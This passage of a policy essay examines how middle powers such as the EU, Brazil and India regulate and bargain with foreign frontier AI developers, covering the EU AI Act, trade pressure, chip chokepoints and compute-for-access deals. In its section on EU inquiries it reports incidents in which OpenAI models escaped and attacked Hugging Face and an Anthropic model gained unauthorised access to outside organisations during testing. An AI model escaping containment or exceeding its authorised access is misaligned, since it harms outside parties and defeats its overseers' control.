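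None of these programmes ends the EU's dependence on American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, following up on its trade deal with the United States. A US export order could therefore delay data centres meant to make Europe less dependent on American decisions.

### Do "swing states" gain influence?

A country that deals with both superpowers might gain influence over the rules for AI as well as a choice of suppliers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that "technological swing states", middle powers with technical skills and no exclusive loyalty, can gain this influence by acting as go-betweens.

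Tran argues that the United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their AI systems because nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on trial evidence, often without a complete account of how the drugs work. Trust in AI would also have to come from audits, certificates and reporting procedures. A country with good relations with both sides could run these procedures or make one side's rules compatible with the other's.

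Tran gives three examples. South Korea delays commitments and keeps its options open. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects, and its rules have become a model for companies in the region. India influences what governments think AI policy is for. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. Tran finds the language of development and inclusion in later negotiations.

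Brokering would be shown to work if a go-between got Washington or Beijing to change something it cared about. South Korea comes closest. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their Chinese factories. But these companies make most of the world's memory chips, and the United States had its own reasons to keep them healthy. South Korea's leverage therefore came from production rather than brokering, and a country fully aligned with Washington could have it too. The waivers were also fragile, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

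Tran also attributes South Korea's place in the top tier of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule to its hedging, but alliance with the United States explains the tiers better. The top tier was for close American allies, and it did not include India, which hedges more than South Korea.

The Indian example shows influence over wording, but Tran gives no case in which that wording changed what a developer built, whom it sold to or how it tested its models. Tran also gives no example of the United States and China relying on Singapore's audits to check each other. The paper does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage, or that the three governments followed a deliberate strategy. It says little about the EU, which has more formal power over companies than any of the three.

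Events since 2025 mostly count against the stronger version of the claim. Good relations with China and Europe did not spare Brazil from American tariffs, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic treated Indian users no better than other users abroad. The position may also become harder to hold. According to Brookings, a draft US State Department letter reported by Reuters in August 2026 warns that countries in Pax Silica, Washington's AI supply-chain group, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. Kazakhstan had just joined both Pax Silica and a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation.

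Being a swing state seems to help a country get better terms. Brazil can host ByteDance and buy from Amazon, and India can accept American help with semiconductors while chairing BRICS. A swing state could broker between the superpowers only if both wanted an agreement but neither trusted the other to verify it. If they ever negotiated limits on AI, a country such as Singapore or India might become very useful, but Tran's cases do not show this happening yet.

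### Where their interests conflict

The four disagree most about Chinese technology. Brazil welcomes Chinese data centres, and China is its largest trading partner. India has banned many Chinese apps, and the EU wants gigafactory operators to buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries". Brazil would lose investment and cheap technology if a coalition excluded Chinese suppliers. But if the coalition admitted them, India might refuse to connect its government systems, and the United States would have a reason to treat the whole group as a security risk.

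They also compete for scarce chips and skilled workers. Brazil, India and the EU are all trying to attract data centres and fill them with chips from the same few American companies. When supply is short, a chip order for a gigafactory in Spain can delay one for a data centre in Ceará. In February 2026 the EU opened an office to help Indian technology workers move to Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. European companies would gain engineers, and the workers would probably earn more, but Sarvam and its Indian competitors might find it harder to hire.

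Support for domestic companies creates a further conflict, because each government wants other countries to buy from its own companies. India may steer its defence sector towards Indian models, which would close that market to Mistral and Cohere. The EU could reserve public contracts for European suppliers. Depending on how it defined "European", a Canadian-owned Cohere might not qualify, even if its models ran in a Schwarz data centre in Germany. The German government would then have reason to want a looser definition than France, because a strict one would benefit Mistral, France's national champion.

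The four also disagree about whether the state should own stakes in AI companies. India plans to take shares in Sarvam, and Canada has invested in Cohere. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, indicated in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) that the EU is unlikely to do the same. If the four tried to build something together, they would first have to agree on whether governments, companies or nobody in particular would own it.

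Sharing is difficult even within the EU. Ten countries, including Germany, want to host a gigafactory, and there will be at most seven. France has indicated that it will bid alone. Others are combining, and *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports on a bid by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states. Spreading them out makes it easier for governments to agree to pay and brings compute closer to more users. But it also splits 600,000 chips across the continent, and a single very large training run works best when the chips are close together.

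A quarrel with Washington would also hurt some countries more than others. The United States is the largest foreign customer for German goods, so American tariffs on cars would hurt Germany far more than Greece or Portugal. India's software companies earn much of their income from American clients. Brazil sells much more to China than to the United States, and has already been through a round of punitive tariffs. Germany and India would therefore face the most risk from any joint policy that might provoke American retaliation, and they are also two of the members such a coalition would most need to keep.

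## Can middle powers regulate AI developers based abroad?

Governments often regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in the domestic market. Toyota builds the cars it sells in the EU to EU safety rules, although EU officials have no authority over its factories in Japan. A middle power could use the same method to influence OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it owns no AI chips.

A middle power's influence over a foreign AI developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving its market. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has revenue of $8 billion a year in the EU and spends half of that on serving European customers. Leaving would cost it $4 billion a year, even if the company as a whole makes no profit, because its training costs would stay the same. It would therefore accept rules that cost it $300 million a year, such as a requirement to test every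 new model for longer. If its revenue in Brazil were $400 million at the same margin, leaving Brazil would cost it only $200 million a year, and it would probably leave rather than accept such rules. Small markets can therefore gain from regulating together. Two countries of Brazil's size with identical rules could make the developer comply, because leaving both would cost it $400 million a year and it would have to do the extra testing only once.

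A government's threat to ban a foreign AI model has to be credible, and it is less so when the alternatives are poor, because losing access to the model would then do more harm to the country's own hospitals and banks.

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy had obtained real changes on its own, but they were easy for OpenAI to make and did not require it to retrain its model.

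### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Lawmakers added these rules late in the negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts, after drafting most of the Act around particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The duties have applied since August 2025:

| Models | What the developer must do |
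|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Models with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. That is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the Act's stricter duties cover every model sold in the EU that is above California's threshold. South Korea's A.X K1 was trained with roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists systemic risks including chemical and biological incidents,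 cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

The Act gives little detail on how thorough the tests must be. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes down in advance how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, compares the results with these limits and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. It must not go ahead if the risk is too high. The obvious weakness is that each company proposes its own limits.

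The Code also gives signatories two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the breach internally 29 days before it told anyone in Australia.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Schwab and colleagues point out that signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of it. Only official technical standards can create that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, but they can choose how to show that they do.

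### What the Commission can do to a developer

For the first year, the Commission could ask developers to cooperate but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

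If Anthropic's revenue were $10.9 billion every quarter, as it expected for the second quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion. This would hurt a company with thin profits, but the power to order a model off the market is a greater threat, because the developer would lose its European revenue for as long as the order lasted.

The right to inspect a model may matter more in practice. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right, and it had no legal remedy when Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1. Schwab and colleagues found official evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

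The AI Office is small for this task. In the spring, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. It can get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. It has also hired outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, to develop tests for loss of control. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has opened a channel for whistleblowers too, which could be especially useful because an employee may know about an incident long before any regulator does.

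### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says the requests showed that the office expected developers to have their documentation ready. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

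Two incidents from the summer were the first test of the Act's limits. OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

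On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and it may lack the authority to investigate these incidents.

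The difficulty is that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption plainly covers both incidents. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU would not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

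*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) offers the Commission some support, arguing that a separate exemption for scientific research is narrow and that a model can come under the Act when a company uses it internally as part of a working system. An agent that OpenAI's staff used for everyday office work might then be covered even if OpenAI had never sold it, but a model still being tested is a harder case.

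Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of the Act, and the Commission's closer to its purpose. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide between them. If the court ruled for the companies, much of their testing would fall outside the strictest AI law that any middle power has. The same gap could limit Australia's planned law.

### Brazil's bill and India's guidelines

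Brazil has been trying to pass a general AI law since 2023. The Senate approved the bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it had not become law by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues stopped updating their records. The bill would require developers to assess risks and to report serious incidents by a deadline that regulators would set. The Senate's text caps fines at R$50 million (roughly $10 million) per violation, which would be a serious penalty for Maritaca AI but a trivial one for OpenAI.

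Brazil's existing rules apply to those who use AI systems or distribute their output, not to the developers. A 2025 resolution requires courts to assess the AI systems they use and to report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours. A 2026 election rule punishes whoever distributes synthetic campaign material. These rules can protect defendants and voters, but they give Brazil no influence over how developers build their models.

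India has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now. Its 2025 AI Governance Guidelines recommend checks throughout a system's life and human approval before an AI takes critical actions on its own. They also propose a national incident database with no penalties for those who report. Schwab and colleagues note that India is the only country in their study to leave out penalties deliberately. The lack of penalties could encourage an Indian bank to admit a mistake, but a foreign developer that wants to hide one can still stay silent.

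India's binding rules mostly concern online platforms, which lose their legal protection for users' posts if they fail to act on certain unlawful material. India's many users could put it in a strong position to ask more of AI developers. But OpenAI has offered Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans, which suggests that it values India more for future growth than for present revenue. Losing the Indian market would therefore cost OpenAI little this year, though it might cost a great deal later.

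### What twenty jurisdictions require

To find out how typical Brazil and India are, Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of nineteen countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI, and an outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing, to distinguish confirmed gaps from missing data.

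| Area | Main result |
|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Sixteen jurisdictions have a provision, but fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | Of 136 provisions, 6 are in binding law, and 90 allow companies to assess themselves |
| Bans and detecting breaches | Of 127 bans, 90 concern uses of AI and 24 concern what a model can do; 56 per cent do not say who would notice a breach |
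| Reporting serious incidents | Ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own, and 19 of the 27 provisions found elsewhere state no penalty |

Only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. The study's main finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

South Korea complicates this result. In their detailed analysis, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the country's AI Framework Act as a second binding provision that reaches the model's developer. Under the article, companies are expected to try to have high-impact systems certified, which may explain why Schwab and colleagues treat it differently elsewhere. Either way, the maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), so a frontier developer has little to fear from it.

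The study probably makes the EU look somewhat more complete than it is, because the authors based their categories partly on EU law, as they acknowledge. They also counted only what documents say, without measuring what officials and companies do. One Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Central bank guidance can have a similar effect, because supervised banks know they will be asked about it at the next inspection.

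Governments can also influence foreign developers indirectly, by setting requirements for the banks and ministries that buy their AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and Japan's government requires tests of the generative AI it buys. A developer that wants these customers has to provide the evidence they need. Governments can set such requirements without a new AI law, but the requirements mainly protect the banks and ministries concerned and would not stop an agent that nobody in the country had bought.

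### Do EU rules change AI elsewhere?

If AI developers followed EU rules everywhere, Brazil and India could benefit without passing any laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU standards the Brussels Effect. According to *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025), Guatemalan companies that want to sell AI in Europe first adopt EU rules for their own products, and then have a reason to lobby for the same rules at home so that local competitors bear the same costs. The Council of the EU hopes that the AI Act will set a global standard, as the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, did for privacy.

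A company applies an EU rule everywhere only if that is cheaper than treating Europe separately. Suppose the EU requires a safety measure that makes a model refuse more requests, and using it worldwide would cost the developer $200 million a year in lost sales outside Europe. If a filter for European users costs $5 million, the developer will use the filter. But if the measure must be part of the model's weights and a second version would cost $1 billion a year, the developer will use the measure everywhere.

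Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of which case is more common. Christoph (2026) argues that most of the AI Act can be met with paperwork. Companies rebuilt their databases under the GDPR and had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but under the AI Act a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a different model for each market would cost too much.

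Both are partly right, because some of the Code's measures can be limited to Europe and others can't. A company can't protect its model's weights against theft only in Europe, since a thief can copy them from any server that holds them. It also needs to test only once whether the model helps with biological weapons, because the results apply in every country. But it can switch many filters on and off by country. In January 2026, after several governments objected to sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok, the social network X announced one restriction for all users and another only for countries where such images were illegal. A developer can also release a model in other countries first and do the work needed for a European release later.

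Companies' documents so far show little sign that the EU's AI Act is influencing developers abroad. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only France's Mistral mentioned the Act explicitly. This is weak evidence against the Act's influence, since its rules for models mostly concern safety and documentation, and the Commission could not yet enforce them when the study came out.

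None of the jurisdictions outside the EU that Schwab and colleagues examined has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's government proposed a text close to the AI Act, but companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, according to an expert they interviewed.

It is also hard to tell what developers would have done without EU rules. Several had published safety policies before the Code existed, and California's law now requires some of the same disclosures. The Brussels Effect seems most plausible for security and testing, where separate European versions make little sense, but nobody has yet shown that the EU made a frontier developer change a model worldwide.

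Even if the Brussels Effect works, it would leave Brazil with rules it did not write. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that European rules do not become legitimate elsewhere just because companies follow them. Brazilians cannot vote for the officials who decide which risks matter, and a European test might miss how a model behaves in Portuguese or in an Indian language.

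### American trade pressure

Developers that dislike a foreign rule can ask the US government for help. Every year the US Trade Representative invites companies to report foreign trade barriers, and technology companies report digital taxes, platform rules and AI laws. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate such measures and respond with tariffs. The government opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in July 2025.

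In August 2025, President Trump warned that countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory could face new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In December, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Within three weeks, the US Trade Representative had named European companies that could face restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Siemens and Mistral. The State Department had also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the platform law, from entering the country.

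The United States has more financial leverage than the EU. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariffs would cost European exporters and American buyers a combined total of roughly €5 billion a year. That is about four times the largest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in the earlier example. The EU has a law for retaliating against economic coercion, but using it could also hurt European exporters.

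American pressure has worked best against single countries. Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of a threat. The EU has yielded less. It fined X and took up its powers over general-purpose models on schedule. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. But many European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

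### Is regulation from abroad counterproductive?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this kind of regulation no longer works and now does harm. Leicht considers the Code's safety chapter well designed but does not expect the EU to enforce it once it becomes a serious burden, because developers can then ask the US administration for help. The GDPR succeeded partly because officials negotiated it before many politicians were paying attention. AI is now a matter of national strategy, and Leicht thinks even a Democratic president would not welcome European control over American developers.

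Leicht sees three harms. American politicians can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", which makes them harder to pass in the United States, where they would matter most. Middle powers use their limited influence to make AI safer for the whole world instead of protecting their own workers and infrastructure. Safety advocates also lose credibility with their own governments when they seem to put a global cause before the national interest. Leicht wants advocates to work on AI's effects on jobs, AI adoption and defences against misuse.

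Leicht wrote before the summer's incidents, which have weakened parts of this argument. The Medicare breach made AI safety a matter of national interest for Australia, which now plans to regulate developers itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The demand makes it harder for Washington to call a similar European inquiry an attack on American companies.

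Leicht also judges the EU's rules mainly by whether they change how developers build models, and doubts that they add much to the transparency California already requires. But under California's law, the information goes to Californian officials. The authorities in Berlin or Canberra need to know about attacks on their own systems, and they cannot count on an American state to tell them. A duty to report incidents is easy for developers to meet and hard to portray as an attack on innovation, so it should survive trade pressure better than a rule that delays a new model. Brazil and India could adopt the same duty, using the same form and deadline, with little extra work for anyone.

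Governments may also have less need to choose between regulation and resilience than the small advocacy groups Leicht is addressing. Australia can both repair its old systems and require developers to report breaches, and it could use the reports to decide which systems to repair first.

Leicht's argument is strongest for demands that are expensive for the developer. Italy obtained privacy notices from OpenAI, and the EU has obtained documents, but no middle power has yet forced a frontier developer to delay or retrain a valuable model against the wishes of the US government. An order to withdraw a profitable model until its developer had made it safer would test the argument much better than a fine for incomplete paperwork, especially if the US threatened tariffs in response.

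## What can middle powers trade or withhold to keep access?

Middle powers have more to bargain with than their markets. Frontier developers need chips, and companies in Asia and Europe make much of the equipment, memory and materials that those chips require. Developers also need electricity and places to build. A government can threaten to withhold these inputs, or offer more of them in return for a promise of access to the best models.

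### Who controls the inputs

After the June 2026 shutdown, Judith Dada listed in the Economist the assets that American allies could pool, as guywj recounts in *The Future's Not Set*. The table covers the main ones, with rough estimates of how long each would take to replace.

| Input | Who controls it | How soon others could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Probably a decade or so; ASML took about two decades to develop them |
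| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss in Germany, the only supplier | About as long as the machines themselves |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; the American company Micron also makes it | Micron can expand, but a new plant takes years |
| Chipmaking chemicals, wafers and equipment | Japanese companies such as JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Electron | Months for some chemicals, years for specialised equipment |
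| Industrial data | German manufacturers, among many others | Partly at once, from factories elsewhere |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway and many others | Two to four years for a new site in another country |

Taiwan is the most important supplier because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence against China, so it is the supplier least likely to threaten to withhold chips.

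Of the four powers, the EU has the strongest position, thanks to ASML and Zeiss. But national governments issue the export licences, so the European Commission cannot withhold chipmaking machines on its own. Brazil has clean electricity and some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, but it mines and refines very little of them. India can offer sites, engineers and future customers, but none of these would be hard to find elsewhere.

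How quickly a chokepoint takes effect also matters. Chipmakers already own hundreds of ASML's most advanced machines and would keep using them if deliveries stopped. A new machine takes months to install and test, so a chip shortage might appear only a year or more later. By contrast, Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the US order. ASML could do harm sooner by refusing repairs and spare parts, but chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, countries a coalition would want as members, would be among the first affected.

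### What ASML has been worth to the Netherlands

guywj calls ASML the most rigorous test of chokepoint leverage that Europe has, and concludes that it gave "almost no real-world leverage" and attracted more American pressure. The history of Dutch export controls mostly supports this.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese chipmaker. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse the following year. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in early 2023. From that September, ASML also needed a Dutch licence to export the better machines of its previous generation. Within weeks the United States extended its own rules to two older ASML models that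 the Dutch had not restricted, on the legal basis that they contained American parts. These concessions were expensive because China bought more than a quarter of the machines ASML sold in 2023.

The Netherlands got little in return. In December 2024 the US government exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters from a further set of controls because their governments already had similar ones. A month later the AI Diffusion Rule put the Netherlands in its top tier, but that tier also included New Zealand, which has no comparable company. In June 2026 Dutch users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

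The usual explanation is escalation dominance, the ability to answer pressure in one area with greater pressure in others. Suppose the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports until Dutch companies were guaranteed access to American models. The US government could ban ASML's San Diego plant from exporting the light sources that ASML's chipmaking machines need, which would halt production in the Netherlands. It could also put tariffs on Dutch goods, restrict Dutch banks' use of dollars, or cast doubt on its promise to defend the country. The Netherlands has no comparable reply in trade, finance or defence. Both governments know this, so the Dutch have little reason to stop the exports in the first place.

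Still, the ASML case tests withholding only indirectly. The Americans wanted the Dutch to sell less to China. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese chipmakers, so nobody knows what such a threat would have achieved.

China did make a threat of this kind, and it worked. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and weapons, and some foreign car factories had to pause production. In a truce that autumn, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies. But China does not depend on American troops, and it had already matched American tariffs with its own. A chokepoint seems to win concessions when its owner can survive the retaliation, which most US allies would struggle to do.

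Withholding a product also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, whose chipmakers were its best customers. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, the chipmakers had kept their factories running with existing stocks and other suppliers, and their government had paid for domestic production.

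### Would pooling the chokepoints help?

guywj's reply is that middle powers have never seriously tried to use their chokepoints together. The essay proposes a coalition that would pool them and negotiate for access to frontier models. If it worked, its members would save the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for a joint frontier model. If it collapsed, they would have learned cheaply that they could not hold together, and a coalition that survived could later build the model. guywj accepts that Washington might pick off the members one by one, but points out that a joint model would face the same danger at a much higher price.

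Middle powers have good reason to try pooling the assets they could withhold, but pooling would strengthen their threat less than the list of assets suggests. A chipmaker needs machines, chemicals and memory all at once. Losing the machines would eventually stop it from expanding, so losing the chemicals as well would do less additional harm than losing them alone. Withholding German industrial data and Norwegian electricity would add even less.

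Pooling helps more by removing alternative suppliers and spreading the retaliation. If Japan joined the Netherlands, chipmakers could not buy older lithography machines from Nikon and Canon, the other established makers. American tariffs on Dutch goods alone would hardly affect American shoppers, whereas tariffs on the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada together would raise many prices. That might not deter the United States, though, since President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country at once in April 2025.

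The members would also suffer from their own embargo. SK Hynix would lose its best customers, and European data centres would wait longer for chips. A smaller threat would be easier to believe. The coalition could announce that it would respond to a cut-off of its members with slower export licences and a lower place in the queue for new machines. That would probably not win new rights, but it might make an American official hesitate to leave allies off a list of exemptions.

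### What is a data-centre site worth?

Offering something is less likely to provoke retaliation than withholding it. The best-developed proposal is compute-for-access, in which a country helps a developer build data centres quickly and the developer guarantees access to its models in return. How much a country can ask for depends on how much the developer gains from building there.

Three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have tried to put a figure on this. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and followed it through twelve years of operation in ten countries. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses from various setbacks:

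| Change at the US site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Most of the cost of delay arises because investors value future money less than money today. The model uses a discount rate of about 6 per cent a year, roughly what large technology companies pay for capital. Delaying the whole $10 billion by a year therefore costs 10 × (1 − 1/1.06), or $0.57 billion, which is close to the model's figure. Land and labour matter much less, because IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere.

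Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. By the same arithmetic, the extra 18 months in Germany compared with the United States would cost a developer about $840 million. Free electricity would offset only about half of that, assuming it saved as much as doubling the American electricity price would cost. Faster permits and grid connections would strengthen Germany's bargaining position far more than subsidies would. India, which ranks fifth of the ten, would move up to second if it built a year faster.

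The three researchers acknowledge that these results are tentative. They estimated construction times partly by judgement, and assumed that a data centre would earn the same in every country. Demand could easily matter more than speed, since a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a site's value. Still, by their estimates, a developer would gain roughly $5.5 billion if a country could open a one-gigawatt site a year earlier than its competitors.

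Developers have other reasons to look beyond the United States. American grids are short of capacity, and several states are considering limits on new data centres. Developers can build quickly in the Gulf, but in March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates. If war delayed construction in the Emirates by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the country would fall from first to sixth in the Carnegie ranking.

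A host also gains some leverage once the data centre is running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to an oil exporter's, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough to do real harm if a government could credibly take it offline. A government can cut off electricity as fast as Washington can cut off a model, which gives electricity an advantage over lithography. But the threat would deter future investors, and it would weaken over time because replacement chips would need to come from American companies. The Carnegie model assumes that operators replace their chips every four years.

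### Can a contract guarantee access?

Nobody appears to have signed a compute-for-access deal with a real guarantee yet. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import chips and could not ask for more. A Norwegian project with OpenAI had the beginnings of such a deal, but the negotiations came before countries were worried about access, and OpenAI has since partly withdrawn. Leicht thinks a country that could build a gigawatt of computing capacity in one to two years could reasonably ask to get the same models as the American market on the same date.

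The promise could come from the US government or from the developer. Leicht prefers the developer because Washington tends to reopen its deals when it wants something else. The UK and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal in 2025 that included data centres. That December, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and the deal stalled. A developer with billions of dollars invested in British data centres would have a reason to lobby its own government for an exemption.

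Tom Reed, the interviewer, doubted that this would count for much in a crisis. He cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic's decision to give the Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos. Leicht answered that a promise of equal treatment would have survived the ban on Fable 5, since Americans had lost the model too. Leicht argues that if the US government considers a model safe enough for every American company, its objections to selling the model to allies cannot be very strong.

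This argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial models but less so for restricted ones such as Mythos 5, because commercial contracts usually excuse a company from supplying what its government forbids it to export. Leicht accepts that access to such models would require more than data centres. The host country's companies and agencies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

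A contract could still specify what happens after a cut-off. For example, it could let the host country take over some of the data centre's chips and run an open-weight model on them until access returned. The host would not get the frontier model back, but its hospitals would keep some AI service, and the developer would lose capacity for as long as the ban lasted. Such a clause seems easier to enforce than a promise of uninterrupted access, because the chips are in the host's territory and its courts could rule on them.

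In an essay on AI imports, Leicht sets such contracts within a national framework. A government would negotiate directly for its own use of AI and also set minimum terms for private companies' contracts, since ordinary subscriptions let the developer change prices and models at will. Leicht divides the dangers into three levels:

| Danger | Protection |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a weaker service | Data centres and software that work with several developers' models |
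| The supplier diverts scarce computing capacity to other uses | Contracts with providers in several countries, and some domestic compute |
| The supplier cuts off access | Secure domestic data centres for national security, and a fallback model from a close ally, such as France's Mistral |

Buyers can handle the first danger well because developers compete for customers. The second is harder to police because a supplier can blame a shortage that the contract does not cover, as oil exporters have done. Leicht does not think anyone can remove the third. An economy that ran entirely on its own models and computers would be safe from a cut-off but, in Leicht's view, too inefficient to afford in normal times.

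### Help for the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought proposes a much larger exchange. Middle powers would provide chips, data centres and diplomatic support to help the United States beat China in AI. In return, they would insist on equal commercial terms and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guarantees. If the United States refused, they would turn to China and send it the chips and chipmaking equipment instead.

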